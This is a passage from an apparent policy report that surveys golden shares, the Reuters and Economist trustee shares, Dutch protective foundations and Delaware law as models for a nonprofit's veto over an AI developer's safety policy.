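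The two countries' wording differs less than the results suggest. Belgium's minister could object whenever he considered that a transfer harmed "the national interest in the energy sector", which is only somewhat more specific than the French text. The Court also relied on Belgium's assurance, which the Commission had not disputed, that the minister had to give reasons and that the courts could review them. The narrow scope and fair procedure of Belgium's rules seem to have mattered at least as much as their definition of the national interest.

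### Spain, BAA and the Dutch approval rights

Spain's approval system covered companies as different as Repsol, an oil company, and Tabacalera, a tobacco company. The Court accepted that public security could justify some control over oil, electricity and telecoms, but found that Spanish officials had too much discretion even in those sectors. It saw no such justification for tobacco or for Argentaria, a commercial bank.

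Britain argued that its share in BAA was a private arrangement in the company's articles, of a kind that any company could adopt, and offered no public-interest defence. The Court disagreed because the government had approved those articles while privatising the airports, and so had acted as a public authority. The Court announced both rulings in *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003). The Independent suggested in *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* that the decision could end golden shares in 24 other British companies. Britain changed BAA's arrangements, and the Commission closed the case in October 2004, according to European Sources Online.

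The Dutch case is the closest of these to a veto over safety policy, because the state's main power was over the companies' own decisions. KPN and TPG needed the state's approval for mergers, share issues and other important steps. The Netherlands, like Britain, argued that the shares were a matter of private company law. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006), the Court treated the shares as a state measure because the government had arranged them during privatisation.

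The Court also rejected the argument that approval rights of this kind would not deter investors. If the state refused to approve a decision that management considered to be in the company's interests, the share price could fall, and that risk might deter even small investors. Post & Parcel reported in *Commission takes the Netherlands to Court of Justice on special powers* that the Commission had made a similar complaint about the state's influence over finance and management.

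The Netherlands gave no public-interest reason for the KPN share. It defended the TPG share as a way to guarantee a universal postal service, an aim the Court accepted. But the government could also refuse consent to a merger or share issue unrelated to that service, and it did not have to apply precise criteria or give reasons. A court could not properly review a refusal made without reasons. The Dutch government responded to the ruling by speeding up talks to cancel its share in TPG, by then called TNT, according to European Sources Online's *EU court says TNT ‘golden shares’ illegal* (2006).

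### Volkswagen

A special German law protected Volkswagen without creating a golden share. It stopped any stockholder from casting more than 20% of the votes. It also required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions, instead of the 75% that German companies normally need. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of the company, so it could block those decisions, and the voting limit kept larger investors from outvoting it. The law also gave Lower Saxony and the federal government two seats each on the supervisory board, as long as they held shares.

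Germany argued that these rules protected workers and small stockholders. In October 2007 the Court found that Germany had not shown why they were necessary for that purpose. Germany then repealed the voting limit and the guaranteed seats but kept the 80% rule, and the Commission sued again, asking for fines. The Commission lost in October 2013. The Court held that Germany had complied, because the 2007 ruling was against the 80% rule only in combination with the voting limit. The Court did not decide whether the 80% rule would have been lawful if the Commission had challenged it separately.

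### Whom the rulings bind

These rulings constrain states, and under the Dutch judgment a government cannot avoid them by putting its veto in a company's articles instead of a statute. A private trust that negotiates a veto with a company's founders and investors is in a different position, because no state has created the restriction. KPN itself later relied on a private foundation to resist an unwelcome bidder in 2013. That might change if a European government required AI developers to give a trust such a veto, since the Court could then treat the requirement as a state measure.

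A European Union government that took a golden share in an AI developer could be challenged as France and the Netherlands were. It could plausibly cite public security as its aim, but a right to approve every change to the developer's policies would be much like the Dutch right. A power to oppose specific changes that created a serious security risk would be easier to defend if the government had to give reasons and act by a deadline. The EU treaty does not bind the United States, whose government has a golden share in US Steel.

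Britain can again create special shares more freely now that it has left the European Union. In December 2024 the Czech company EP Group, which was buying the owner of Royal Mail, agreed to give the government one. Under EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024), Royal Mail would need consent to move its headquarters or tax residence out of the United Kingdom, or to change the terms of the share. The share costs £1, pays no dividend and carries no vote at general meetings. The BBC, in *Royal Mail takeover by Czech billionaire approved*, reported that it would also cover major changes of ownership, but the deed's terms do not include them.

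The share gives the government no special right to information, though the rest of the deed provides for annual compliance reports and an outside monitor for five years. An escape clause lets Royal Mail move without consent, and cancel the share, if its board takes independent advice and reasonably determines that new British taxes are unfair to the company and have seriously harmed its finances. A similar clause in an AI developer's charter might let the board suspend a safety veto when it judged that a less careful rival was gaining an unfair advantage. Anthropic's old policy had an exception roughly like this.

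### Lessons for a private veto

The nonprofit that owns the hypothetical Class S share could borrow much of the Belgian procedure. The charter would name the dangers the veto is meant to prevent, set a deadline for the nonprofit's answer, and require written reasons for a refusal. A nonvoting representative would attend board meetings and hear directly about any proposal to loosen the safety policy. In Belgium, if the company failed to invite the representatives to a meeting, their four days began only when they learned of the decision, so the board could not let the period expire by meeting in secret.

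A right to object only after the fact would work poorly for an AI developer. A minister may still be able to reverse the sale of a pipeline, but a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Class S share should therefore require consent in advance, or at least suspend a looser policy until the deadline for objecting passes. The charter would also have to specify whether silence counts as consent. Silence counted as consent in Belgium, but a nonprofit with few staff might prefer the opposite rule.

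Listing precise grounds for refusal in the charter also has a drawback, because the company can go to court and argue that a particular refusal falls outside the list. A nonprofit free to refuse for any reason would be harder to challenge, but investors would have more reason to fear it and might demand a lower price for their shares.

Better drafting alone would not have kept Britoil or Jaguar independent, because the ministers who held the shares were willing to let the companies go. An AI developer might offer its nonprofit a bargain like BP's, with more money for safety research in exchange for dropping an expensive test. That could be a good trade, but the nonprofit would need to be willing to refuse a bad one. It would have more bargaining power than Ridley did if its share had no expiry date. It could also avoid Morrison's position after 1990 by making its consent conditional, with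 the old test applying again if the company stopped paying for the research.

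## The special shares that protect editors at Reuters and The Economist

Ministers gave up the golden shares in Jaguar and Britoil within a few years. Reuters has had one since 1984, and independent trustees hold special shares in The Economist. Both arrangements protect journalists from the company's owners, so they are the closest long-running precedents for a share that would protect a safety policy. But Reuters' trustees agreed to a takeover that their own rules seemed to forbid, and neither group of trustees decides what the journalists publish.

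### The Reuters share and its principles

In 1941 the British newspaper groups that owned Reuters agreed on rules to protect it from censorship and wartime propaganda. Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* gives the current version, which in short requires that:

1. no single interest, group or faction gains control of Reuters;
2. the whole company keeps its integrity, independence and freedom from bias;
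3. Reuters supplies reliable, unbiased news to its customers;
4. the company considers the many interests it serves besides the media;
5. the company does all it can to develop its services and stay a leader in the news and information business.

Reuters' owners listed the company on the stock market in 1984. To keep the Principles in force, they set up a separate company, whose directors are known as trustees, to hold a single "Founders Share". According to a pamphlet by the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2017), as it is now called, the share let the trustees limit every investor to a 15% holding and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution. An investor who went over the limit would lose the votes on the holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess.

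The best evidence that this worked is a second-hand story from Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister. He was chairman of the trustees when he told it in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters correspondent. Around the time of the flotation, the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch, who was also a Reuters director, built up a stake of more than 15%. The trustees told him to sell down to the limit and warned that they would otherwise sell the shares for him, and he complied. Ellemann-Jensen became a trustee only in 2001 and had heard this from his predecessor. The trustees' pamphlet also credits their "absolute refusal" to relax the limit with defeating attacks on Reuters' independence, but it doesn't identify the attackers.

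### The Thomson takeover

In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for £8.7 billion. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own 53% of the combined business. That stake broke the 15% limit and appeared to break the first Principle, but the trustees supported the deal. Unions in Britain and America accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses" through the Principles, as reported in Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007).

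Ellemann-Jensen defended the decision by pointing to the fifth Principle. He said Reuters could no longer afford to stay a leader in its industry. He recalled French Impressionist paintings on the boardroom floor at his first trustees' meeting, but the paintings were gone by the second meeting and the building by the third. He thought the trustees could have refused Thomson, but that Reuters would then have kept declining. After a pause, he conceded that the interviewer had a point in suggesting that the takeover showed the trustees were powerless against a big deal that both sides wanted.

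In return for the trustees' consent, Thomson agreed to apply the Principles to the whole combined company. Woodbridge promised to vote in support of the Principles and to get the trustees' agreement before passing its majority to anyone who had not made the same promise. The trustees would regain their old powers if Woodbridge's stake fell to 35% or less.

The trustees also made Woodbridge an "approved person", exempt from the ownership limit. They cannot withdraw that approval as long as the Thomson family controls Woodbridge. In the agreement drawn up for the takeover, Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2008), the parties dealt with the first Principle by declaring that the deal complied with it. Those parties included the bodies most likely to object, namely the trustees' company and the press associations that had once owned Reuters.

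An AI developer could make the same case for loosening its safety policy, arguing that if it falls behind less careful rivals, it will have no influence over how anyone builds AI. If a charter required the nonprofit both to protect safety and to keep the developer at the front of the industry, the nonprofit would have a respectable reason to agree.

### What the Founders Share can block

Thomson Reuters' *Form 6-K* (2018) includes the company's articles, which set out the terms of the share. The share pays no dividend and normally has no vote on ordinary business. It gains votes when an investor the trustees have not approved acquires a large stake.

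| Situation | Votes the trustees can cast |
|---|---|
| An unapproved investor owns 15% or more | A hundred times the votes of all the other stockholders, split the same way |
| An unapproved investor has or seeks 30% or more, and approved owners hold 35% of the votes or less | Enough to pass or defeat any resolution |
| The same, but approved owners hold more than 35% and less than the majority needed | Enough to give the approved owners that majority, or one more than the investor's votes, whichever is greater |
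| The same, but approved owners have the majority needed and vote as they promised the trustees | None |

Suppose an unapproved investor owns 25 of a company's 100 shares and votes them all for a resolution. The other stockholders split 30 for and 45 against, so the resolution would normally pass by 55 votes to 45. The Founders Share adds 3,000 votes for and 4,500 against, in the same proportion as the other stockholders' votes, and the resolution fails. The trustees cannot choose a side at this stage, because they must cast all of these votes or none.

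The powers at 30% go further, since they can let the trustees decide the result themselves. To use them, the trustees must give notice that they reasonably believe someone has reached or is seeking a 30% stake, and that their hundredfold votes are not enough to uphold the Principles. Nobody can challenge the notice for lacking a reasonable basis. Belgium's energy minister, by contrast, had to give reasons that a court could review.

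These voting powers matter little at present. Woodbridge owned about 70% of the company in March 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is more than the two-thirds majority needed for the most important resolutions, so the Founders Share would add no votes in a fight over control as long as Woodbridge kept its promises. An outsider could hardly reach 30% without buying shares from Woodbridge. The trustees' main check on the family is a contract that lets them review how Woodbridge plans to vote on each resolution and demand that it vote consistently with the Principles.

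The share also carries an ordinary class veto, which applies whoever owns the company. Thomson Reuters needs the trustees' written consent to wind itself up, issue most kinds of new voting stock or change the rights of the Founders Share. It also needs their consent to sell Reuters to an outsider or ratify a breach of the share's terms, and for any material purchase or disposal by the news business.

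### The Blackstone sale

In 2018, Thomson Reuters sold 55% of its financial data division, its largest division and the main customer for Reuters news, to a group led by the investment firm Blackstone. By accepting the Thomson takeover, the trustees had won coverage of the entire group, including this division, under the first and third Principles. They agreed to narrow both Principles to Reuters alone, ending the wider coverage after ten years.

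The Baron's *Safeguarding Reuters* was sceptical of the trustees, saying they had "nodded through" the earlier takeover. But it also described the news agency's gain, which was at least $325 million a year from the division for 30 years, adjusted for inflation. At the time, Reuters was losing about a dollar for every dollar it earned from selling news to the media.

The 2018 articles give the trustees an explicit veto over a sale of Reuters. The list of rights in their 2017 pamphlet doesn't include it, so they probably gained it in the same deal. In The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), Ellemann-Jensen could only predict that the trustees would find a way to stop such a sale. The deal looks like a reasonable trade on balance, because the trustees gave up some of their claim over a data business and got money and firmer protection for the newsroom.

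### Who the Reuters trustees are

There were 15 trustees in March 2026, from politics, diplomacy, the media and business. They serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. A nomination committee proposes new trustees and the existing ones appoint them. Five of the committee's members are trustees (the chair, the deputy and three whom the chair picks). Press associations from Britain and Australia also have seats, and the chair appoints two more members after consulting the European Court of Human Rights. Thomson Reuters' board currently has one representative on the committee, so the company can influence the choice of trustees but cannot pick them alone.

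Thomson Reuters probably pays the trustees' costs. The Founders Share earns nothing, and the trustees' agreement with the company and the press associations, in Thomson Reuters' *Form 6-K* (2021), has a section on indemnities and administrative services. A nonprofit that held a safety veto would have the same problem of depending on the AI developer for its budget.

### The Economist

No single owner controls The Economist. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, owns 43.4% of the group, including all of its "B" special shares, according to The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026). But no shareholder, alone or acting with others, may cast more than 20% of the votes. The articles also bar anyone from owning more than half of the shares.

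The Economist's trustees hold a separate set of shares, and the company needs their consent for certain corporate actions. They also appoint the editor, according to the group's website, as quoted by Press Gazette. This is a stronger right than the Reuters trustees have, because Thomson Reuters only has to consult them before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief.

The Economist has had two large changes of ownership in recent years. In July 2015 the publisher Pearson, which owned half of the group, was negotiating its exit with the board and the trustees, according to *Pearson in talks to sell stake in The Economist* (2015), a Reuters report in Fortune. Exor bought most of Pearson's stake, and The Economist bought back the rest for £182 million, according to Axios' *Rothschild family sells 27% stake in The Economist to Canadian billionaire* (2026).

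The second sale began when Lynn Forester de Rothschild, whose family owned 26.9%, decided to leave. She had pressed for higher profit margins and larger dividends without success, according to Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*. The family missed its own January deadline for a sale. Some people wondered whether the price was too high, and others wondered whether the trustees could agree on a buyer.

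In March 2026 Stephen Smith, a Canadian mortgage billionaire, agreed to buy the stake, reportedly worth about £402 million. The deal needed approval from the four trustees and the board, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Canadian billionaire buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026). Slaughter and May, Smith's lawyers, said it closed on 23 April, so the trustees must have agreed. Smith and Exor now own about 70% of the company between them, but they can cast at most 40% of the votes, or 20% if they act together.

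### Deterrence or good luck

Neither group of trustees has publicly refused a finished deal. Would-be buyers may have expected a refusal and stayed away, or perhaps nobody unsuitable ever wanted to buy. The length of time these shares have survived doesn't show which explanation is right. The years since 2008 are especially weak evidence in the case of Reuters, because nobody could have taken it over without Woodbridge's agreement, whatever rights the trustees had.

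A better test is whether the structure stopped people who wanted what it was meant to prevent. Murdoch was one such person, if the story is accurate, and he backed down. Rothschild wanted more profit from The Economist but could not get her way, even though her family owned more than a quarter of it, and she eventually sold. The voting cap probably helped more than the trustees' veto, since it kept her from turning a large investment into control.

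Thomson's offer for Reuters is the main counterexample. The offer was attractive, Reuters was struggling, and the trustees came to believe that accepting would serve the Principles better than refusing. Trustees seem able to use the special shares to stop an owner they distrust, but there is much less evidence that they will turn down a buyer they like when the company needs money. A nonprofit guarding a safety policy would more often be in a situation like the second, with requests coming from executives it knew and generally trusted.

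### Editors and safety tests

Both companies' trustees mainly guard ownership and senior appointments. Takeovers are rare and hard to hide, and a company can check the 15% threshold against its register of stockholders. The Reuters trustees can therefore do their job with as few as two meetings a year. A safety policy changes far more often. Anthropic revised its policy in February, April and May of 2026, and interpreting some of the edits required technical knowledge. A body that met twice a year would either delay such changes for months or approve them without understanding them.

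The trustees also stay out of daily journalism. Ellemann-Jensen said that they were neither an ombudsman nor a court, and could not look into everything at a company with 60,000 employees. They did argue at length and repeatedly about Breakingviews, Reuters' commentary service, whose columnists take sides. He thought it was arguably incompatible with the Principle on freedom from bias. The trustees reached no conclusion, and Reuters went on publishing it.

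A proposal to loosen a safety policy is more like the Breakingviews case than a takeover. It concerns what the company makes and sells, reasonable people can disagree about whether it breaks the principle, and the company earns money while the guardians deliberate. The Founders Share gives its trustees no veto over such a decision. A news company's owners also have a commercial reason to leave editors alone, because customers pay for news they can trust. An AI developer may have less commercial reason to keep a safety test, because its customers may never notice that the test has been dropped.

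The Reuters trustees do have one veto over a business decision. The London Stock Exchange Group now owns the data division that Blackstone's group bought, and pays Reuters for its news under a 30-year contract. Under a 2020 agreement summarised in Thomson Reuters' annual report, Reuters needs the trustees' consent for any change to that contract that would reduce the annual fee, significantly raise Reuters' costs without reimbursement, or alter any term about the Principles. The veto works because it covers one document and specifies the harmful changes. A veto over a safety policy could also specify particular tests and thresholds, though AI developers replace those much more often than a news agency renegotiates a contract of this length.

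An AI developer could instead copy The Economist and let the nonprofit appoint the person in charge of safety. That person could work on the details every day, as an editor does, and management could not install someone more accommodating. An editor decides what goes into the newspaper, but OpenAI's internal safety group can only make recommendations, so the nonprofit's appointee would need the authority to stop a release. The charter would have to protect that authority as well as the appointment.

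## Dutch priority shares and foundation-held preference shares

The Reuters Founders Share gives its trustees a standing veto over some actions, plus extra votes if an unapproved investor buys a large stake. Dutch companies usually put these powers into separate kinds of shares. Priority shares carry standing rights, such as approving certain decisions. The company issues protective preference shares only when a threat appears, giving a friendly foundation enough votes to block a bidder.

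When the Dutch government privatised KPN in 1994, the state held a special share and a private foundation held an option on preference shares, so the company had both kinds of protection. The European Court ruled against the state's special share in 2006.

### Priority shares

A company's charter can attach special governance rights to priority shares. According to Chambers' *Shareholders’ Rights & Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), the holder may be able to make binding nominations for the board, or important transactions and events, such as amending the charter or dissolving the company, may require the holder's approval. Chambers also lists priority shares held by friendly foundations among the usual Dutch defences against activist investors.

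At some companies where the board makes binding nominations, stockholders can reject a nominee only with two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must also represent more than half of the issued capital (Chazen and Werdmuller, 2015, *The Dutch Poison Pill*). If the owners of 60 out of 100 shares attend a meeting, two-thirds of them is only 40 votes, but the capital requirement raises the number to 51, or 85% of the votes in the room.

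If the hypothetical Class S company were Dutch, the nonprofit's share would be a priority share with one approval right. Stockholders cannot outvote an approval right, but such rights usually cover events that affect the whole company, and one covering a safety policy would be unusual.

### What the option costs and what it buys

A company must set up protective preference shares in advance. The charter must authorise the class, and the stockholders must approve the issue of shares or delegate that power to the board for up to five years. The company then grants a foundation (*stichting* in Dutch) a call option, which is a right to buy new preference shares at a fixed price. Companies usually do this before they list on a stock exchange, when there are few outside investors to object. The foundation decides when a threat is serious enough to use the option.

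The price depends on the shares' nominal value, a face value set in the charter that may be far below the market price. Dutch law requires the foundation to pay only a quarter of that nominal value at first.

Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares that trade at €10 each. Its foundation has an option on 100 preference shares with a nominal value of €0.10. The foundation would pay 100 × €0.10 × 25%, or €2.50. A bidder who bought 100 votes on the market would pay €1,000. If a bidder already owns 60 ordinary shares, the option changes the votes as follows:

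| | Before the option is used | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder | 60 of 100 votes (60%) | 60 of 200 votes (30%) |
| Other stockholders | 40 of 100 votes (40%) | 40 of 200 votes (20%) |
| Foundation | None | 100 of 200 votes (50%) |

The bidder could have replaced the board before, but now it would fail even if every other stockholder joined it, because 100 votes out of 200 is not a majority. The foundation needs only one more vote to pass an ordinary resolution. KPN's option covers one share fewer than the company has already issued, according to Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN*. In the example, that would be 99 preference shares, or 49.7% of the votes.

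The foundation normally borrows the money from a bank and covers the interest with the fixed dividend on the preference shares. At KPN the dividend rate is one percentage point above a standard interbank rate, calculated on the amount the foundation has paid. The foundation therefore has almost no financial stake in whether the bid succeeds.

### A foundation without owners

A stichting has no members or stockholders, so nobody can buy it. Its board holds all its powers and usually chooses its own new members. Chazen and Werdmuller write that board members answer to nobody, although a court can remove them in limited circumstances. The main legal limit on the board is the foundation's charter, which states its purpose. KPN's foundation must protect the interests of KPN and everyone involved with it, and resist influences that threaten the company's continuity, independence or identity.

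The foundation's board is supposed to be independent of the company. PostNL, the Dutch postal company, reports that every member of its foundation's board meets this standard. Dutch takeover law normally requires anyone who gains 30% of the votes to bid for the whole company, but it exempts a protective foundation for up to two years if the foundation is independent.

In practice, the company sets up the foundation and arranges its first board. Chazen and Werdmuller note that the defence works only if that board shares the concerns of the company's directors. Typical members are former chief executives, law professors and retired corporate lawyers. Blenkinsop (2013) reported in *Mexican telecoms invader comes up against Dutch fortress* that the board of KPN's foundation included former heads of KLM and Shell Netherlands, and that some of its members sat on the boards of other protective foundations.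 A later list in *Board of the Foundation* (Foundation Preference Shares B KPN) includes a deputy judge of the Enterprise Chamber, the court that hears disputes about these defences.

People with such backgrounds may tend to see a dispute as management does, even if they have no ties to the company. That is less of a problem in a takeover, where the foundation and management are meant to be on the same side, but a nonprofit guarding a safety policy would need to be able to disagree with management.

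### What the Dutch courts allow

The Enterprise Chamber is part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, and its judges sit with non-lawyers such as former accountants. Stockholders with a large enough stake can ask it to investigate how a company is run. If the investigators' report leads the court to find mismanagement, it can take measures to correct it. The court can also order almost any kind of temporary relief while the case continues, which is often what the parties really want. It cannot award damages, and its decisions can be appealed only to the Dutch Supreme Court, on points of law.

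An early dispute concerned Rodamco North America (RNA), a property company that had issued shares to a friendly institution to fend off its Australian competitor Westfield, according to Estates Gazette's *Verdict expected over Rodamco NA/Westfield merger* (2002). In March 2002 the Enterprise Chamber allowed RNA's stockholders to vote on an offer of €54.11 a share from Westfield and two partners. RNA also had to change the terms on which its managers would receive severance pay after a takeover. The company rejected the court's reasoning and appealed, as it announced in *RNA implements ruling Enterprise Chamber and will file for appeal*.

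The Supreme Court's 2003 decision in that case set the general standard. A company may defend itself against a change of control, but the defence must be temporary and proportionate to the threat. It should give the board time to talk to the bidder and consider the interests of everyone involved.

Two activist investors in Stork, an industrial company, wanted to replace its supervisory board (the directors who oversee management) and force the sale of some businesses. Stork's foundation used its option to take preference shares to stop them. In January 2007, the Enterprise Chamber read the option agreement strictly and ordered the shares' cancellation, because the agreement covered hostile bidders and corporate raiders but not activists. The court also stopped the investors from dismissing the board while talks about strategy continued, and appointed three neutral directors, who oversaw a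 settlement. Companies have since drafted their options more broadly.

ASM International (ASMI), which makes chipmaking equipment, faced a similar challenge in 2008. The British pension fund Hermes owned 15% and the American hedge fund Fursa owned 6%. They wanted to remove the chief executive, whose father had founded the company and owned 21%. Shortly before the stockholders' meeting on 21 May, ASMI's foundation exercised its option and obtained just over 29% of the votes. That would have reduced the two funds' combined share of the votes from 21% to about 15%, and they concluded that they could no longer win.

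The funds asked the Enterprise Chamber for an investigation, and it ordered one that covered the original grant of the option in the 1990s. But the Hoge Raad (2010), the Dutch Supreme Court, overturned that decision on 9 July 2010. It held that the board sets strategy and does not have to involve stockholders in its decisions unless the law or the charter requires it. It also held that the foundation's use of its option was not part of ASMI's own policy, so an investigation into ASMI could not cover it. Anyone who wanted to hold the foundation's directors to account would have to start a separate case in another court.

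This made the foundation much harder to challenge, though the ruling did not declare its action lawful. Chazen and Werdmuller suggest that a future challenger could bring the option back within the investigation by presenting it as part of the company's overall defence. The foundation apparently no longer held the preference shares by the time of the ruling, since AFM's *Stichting Continuïteit ASM International* (2009), an entry in the Dutch market regulator's register, shows that it again held an option on 3 August 2009.

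### KPN and América Móvil

On 9 August 2013 América Móvil, the Mexican telecoms group controlled by Carlos Slim, announced that it would bid for KPN. It proposed to pay €2.40 a share, or €7.2 billion, for about 70% of KPN's ordinary shares, which implies that it already owned roughly 30%.

KPN's foundation expressed concern four days later and exercised its option on 29 August. It received 4,258,098,272 preference shares, or 49.9% of the votes, which cut América Móvil's voting share to about 15%. The foundation paid €255 million for the shares, when KPN was worth about €10 billion. This was expensive by Dutch standards because KPN's shares had a nominal value of €0.24, while many companies use one cent.

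In its announcement, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013) accused América Móvil of deliberately choosing a hostile approach. América Móvil had not first tried to agree a merger protocol, which would have set out commitments on matters such as jobs, strategy and infrastructure. The foundation wanted the company to negotiate with KPN's board and the Dutch government. Dutch law did not require a protocol, so some lawyers questioned whether the lack of one was a good reason for the foundation to act. Telecompaper's *KPN foundation to give up controlling stake* cites a newspaper report that the foundation was also worried about foreign ownership of the network behind the 112 emergency number.

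América Móvil began discussing the price with KPN but dropped the bid in October, saying that the foundation had made it "impossible", according to Connectivity Business. It never challenged the preference shares in court. The foundation asked KPN on 10 November to cancel the shares, and shareholders approved this on 10 January 2014. KPN completed the cancellation on 21 March (KPN, 2014), so the shares existed for just under seven months.

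### Mylan and Teva

The American drug company Mylan became legally Dutch through a merger in early 2015. On 3 April it granted a foundation an option on preference shares, and on 21 April its Israeli competitor Teva proposed to buy it for $82 a share, or about $40 billion. In June Teva bought 4.61% of Mylan so that it could go to the Enterprise Chamber if necessary, according to Pharma Focus Asia's *Teva completes the purchase of 4.61 Percent Interest in Mylan N.V* (2015).

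The foundation exercised its option on 23 July. It acquired 488,388,431 preference shares, as many as there were ordinary shares, for €4.9 million, according to a Mylan filing. The foundation argued that a takeover by Teva would damage competition in generic drugs. Teva (2015) called the decision "unwarranted" and said it relied on false assumptions.

The timing probably had more to do with Mylan's own bid for the drug company Perrigo, which Mylan's stockholders were about to vote on. Chazen and Werdmuller report that observers expected the foundation to cast just enough votes to cancel out any opposition from Teva. The foundation could therefore help Mylan's management win approval for an acquisition, as well as keep a bidder out.

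Four days later Teva agreed to buy another company's generics business and dropped its bid for Mylan. It must have been negotiating that purchase for some time, so the preference shares were probably not its only reason for dropping the bid. On 19 September the foundation asked Mylan to cancel the shares because it was satisfied that the threats had been "sufficiently addressed", according to Mylan (2015). Cancellation also required action by Mylan's stockholders.

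KPN's and Mylan's foundations both asked for their preference shares to be cancelled within eleven weeks, which fits the Supreme Court's view that a defence should be temporary. Neither case tested how long a foundation could keep blocking a bid that most ordinary stockholders wanted to accept.

### The investors' case and the reply

Investors object that the device takes away their votes when those votes matter most. During the ASMI dispute, Computable reported an argument that this makes it harder for all Dutch companies to raise money abroad. The Dutch investors' association VEB (2010) called the Supreme Court's ruling very disappointing and thought it had partly undone years of progress in corporate governance.

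Investors may also find it hard to get rid of an option they dislike. In April 2006 KPN's stockholders refused to renew the board's authority to issue preference shares. KPN lost its own right to place such shares with the foundation, but the foundation kept its call option and used it seven years later. Mylan's stockholders approved the company's move to the Netherlands, but American regulators reportedly doubted that the stockholders understood the defences that came with it. In October 2015 the regulators began requiring separate votes on important governance changes in mergers of this type.

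Companies reply that the shares give them time. *Dutch Cabinet proposal for 'legal time out' in case of hostile takeovers* (2018), by the law firm Buren, summarises a doctoral thesis that considered the shares by far the most effective way to gain it. KPN's foundation, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, says in its *Policy of the Foundation* that it should normally vote its shares for only a limited period, because management should not ignore changes in the balance of power among stockholders for long. Even VEB broadly supported the foundation against América Móvil, because it thought the bid was too low. A fund manager quoted by Blenkinsop expected the move to produce a higher price. But América Móvil walked away and never made KPN's stockholders a better offer.

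The device has remained popular despite these objections. Most large and medium-sized Dutch companies listed in the Netherlands had granted such options in 2014, and Buren put the figure at more than half of all Dutch listed companies in 2018. Foundations rarely exercise the options. Chazen and Werdmuller knew of only four cases in the 15 years to 2015: Stork, ASMI, KPN and Mylan. They think the existence of an option is normally enough to deter a bidder.

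### Which device suits a safety policy

An approval right like those on priority shares would stop the directors of the Class S company from quietly dropping a safety test. If the nonprofit had only an option on preference shares, it could get half the votes at a stockholders' meeting, but the stockholders don't decide the safety policy. Under the ASMI ruling, a Dutch board would not have to consult them about strategy. The nonprofit could try to replace the directors, but it would need some support from other stockholders and time to call a meeting.

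The nonprofit might also struggle to show that it was entitled to use the option. Wording like KPN's refers to influences that threaten the company's continuity, independence or identity. An AI developer founded to promote safety could arguably lose its identity by abandoning its safety policy, but dropping one test would hardly qualify. The Stork case shows that a court may cancel the shares if the foundation goes beyond the agreed wording.

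Emergency votes mainly protect the existing directors from outsiders. That helps if a less careful company tries to buy the developer, and a nonprofit could reasonably want an option for that purpose as well as an approval right. But an option held by people who usually agree with the directors is little use if the directors themselves are loosening the policy.

PostNL also lets its foundation ask the Enterprise Chamber to investigate the company's policy and conduct, even when the foundation owns no shares. This right may be worth copying because it would help a nonprofit that suspected an AI developer of skipping tests or interpreting its safety policy too loosely, since neither involves an amendment that the nonprofit could refuse to approve. Delaware has no procedure quite like the Dutch one, so the Class S charter would have to give the nonprofit its own right to send in investigators.

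## Choosing between the charter and a contract

The approval rights on a Dutch priority share are in the company's charter. A Delaware company can put a veto in its charter or sign a contract promising not to act without somebody's consent. The choice matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because Delaware law governs both operating companies. Between 2024 and 2026, Delaware's judges and legislators disagreed about whether such contracts were lawful. The dispute left contractual vetoes more legally secure, and it also strengthened the case for putting a veto in the charter.

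### What the statute lets a charter do

Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives the board the power to manage the company by default, but the charter can give part of that power to somebody else to exercise instead. Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to define, limit or regulate the powers of the directors, the stockholders or any class of stockholders, as long as the terms are not contrary to Delaware law.

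Under section 151(a), the charter can list a class's special rights, or it can authorise the board to create new preferred stock and choose the terms later. Lawyers call the second option blank-check authority. To use it, the board adopts a resolution setting the terms and files it with the state as a certificate of designations. Under the Delaware Code, filing the certificate amends the charter, even though the stockholders have not voted on those terms.

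If the hypothetical Class S company's charter already contains blank-check authority, four of its seven directors could create the veto by approving the share at a full meeting. Otherwise, the common stockholders would have to approve an ordinary charter amendment.

The charter would not have to reproduce the safety policy. Class rights can depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by any person or body, if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the rights. The Class S terms could refer to the version of the policy that the nonprofit last approved. They could even make the veto depend on the nonprofit's own finding that a proposed change would loosen the policy.

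### Ken Moelis's eighteen approvals

The dispute over contracts began with Moelis & Company, an investment bank that Ken Moelis founded in 2007. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with Ken Moelis and three entities he controlled. The agreement required the board to get his written approval for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, appointing or removing senior officers, paying most dividends and amending the charter. It also let him choose candidates for a majority of the board seats.

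Moelis held 96.8% of the votes after the flotation, so he hardly needed the agreement at first. He later sold shares, and by early 2024 he had about 6.5% of the equity and 40.4% of the votes, but he still had all 18 approval rights.

The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund, which had bought shares in November 2014, sued in March 2023. It argued that the agreement violated section 141(a) by taking management of the company away from the board. The company replied that every contract limits a board in some way. For example, a company with an exclusive supplier cannot buy elsewhere, and a lender may bar a borrower from paying dividends.

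In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, ruled mostly for the fund in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. The judge distinguished commercial contracts from those that determine how a company governs itself, and placed the Moelis agreement in the second group (Laster, 2024). The agreement was not part of any commercial deal, its only parties were the company, the founder and his entities, and the board could not end it.

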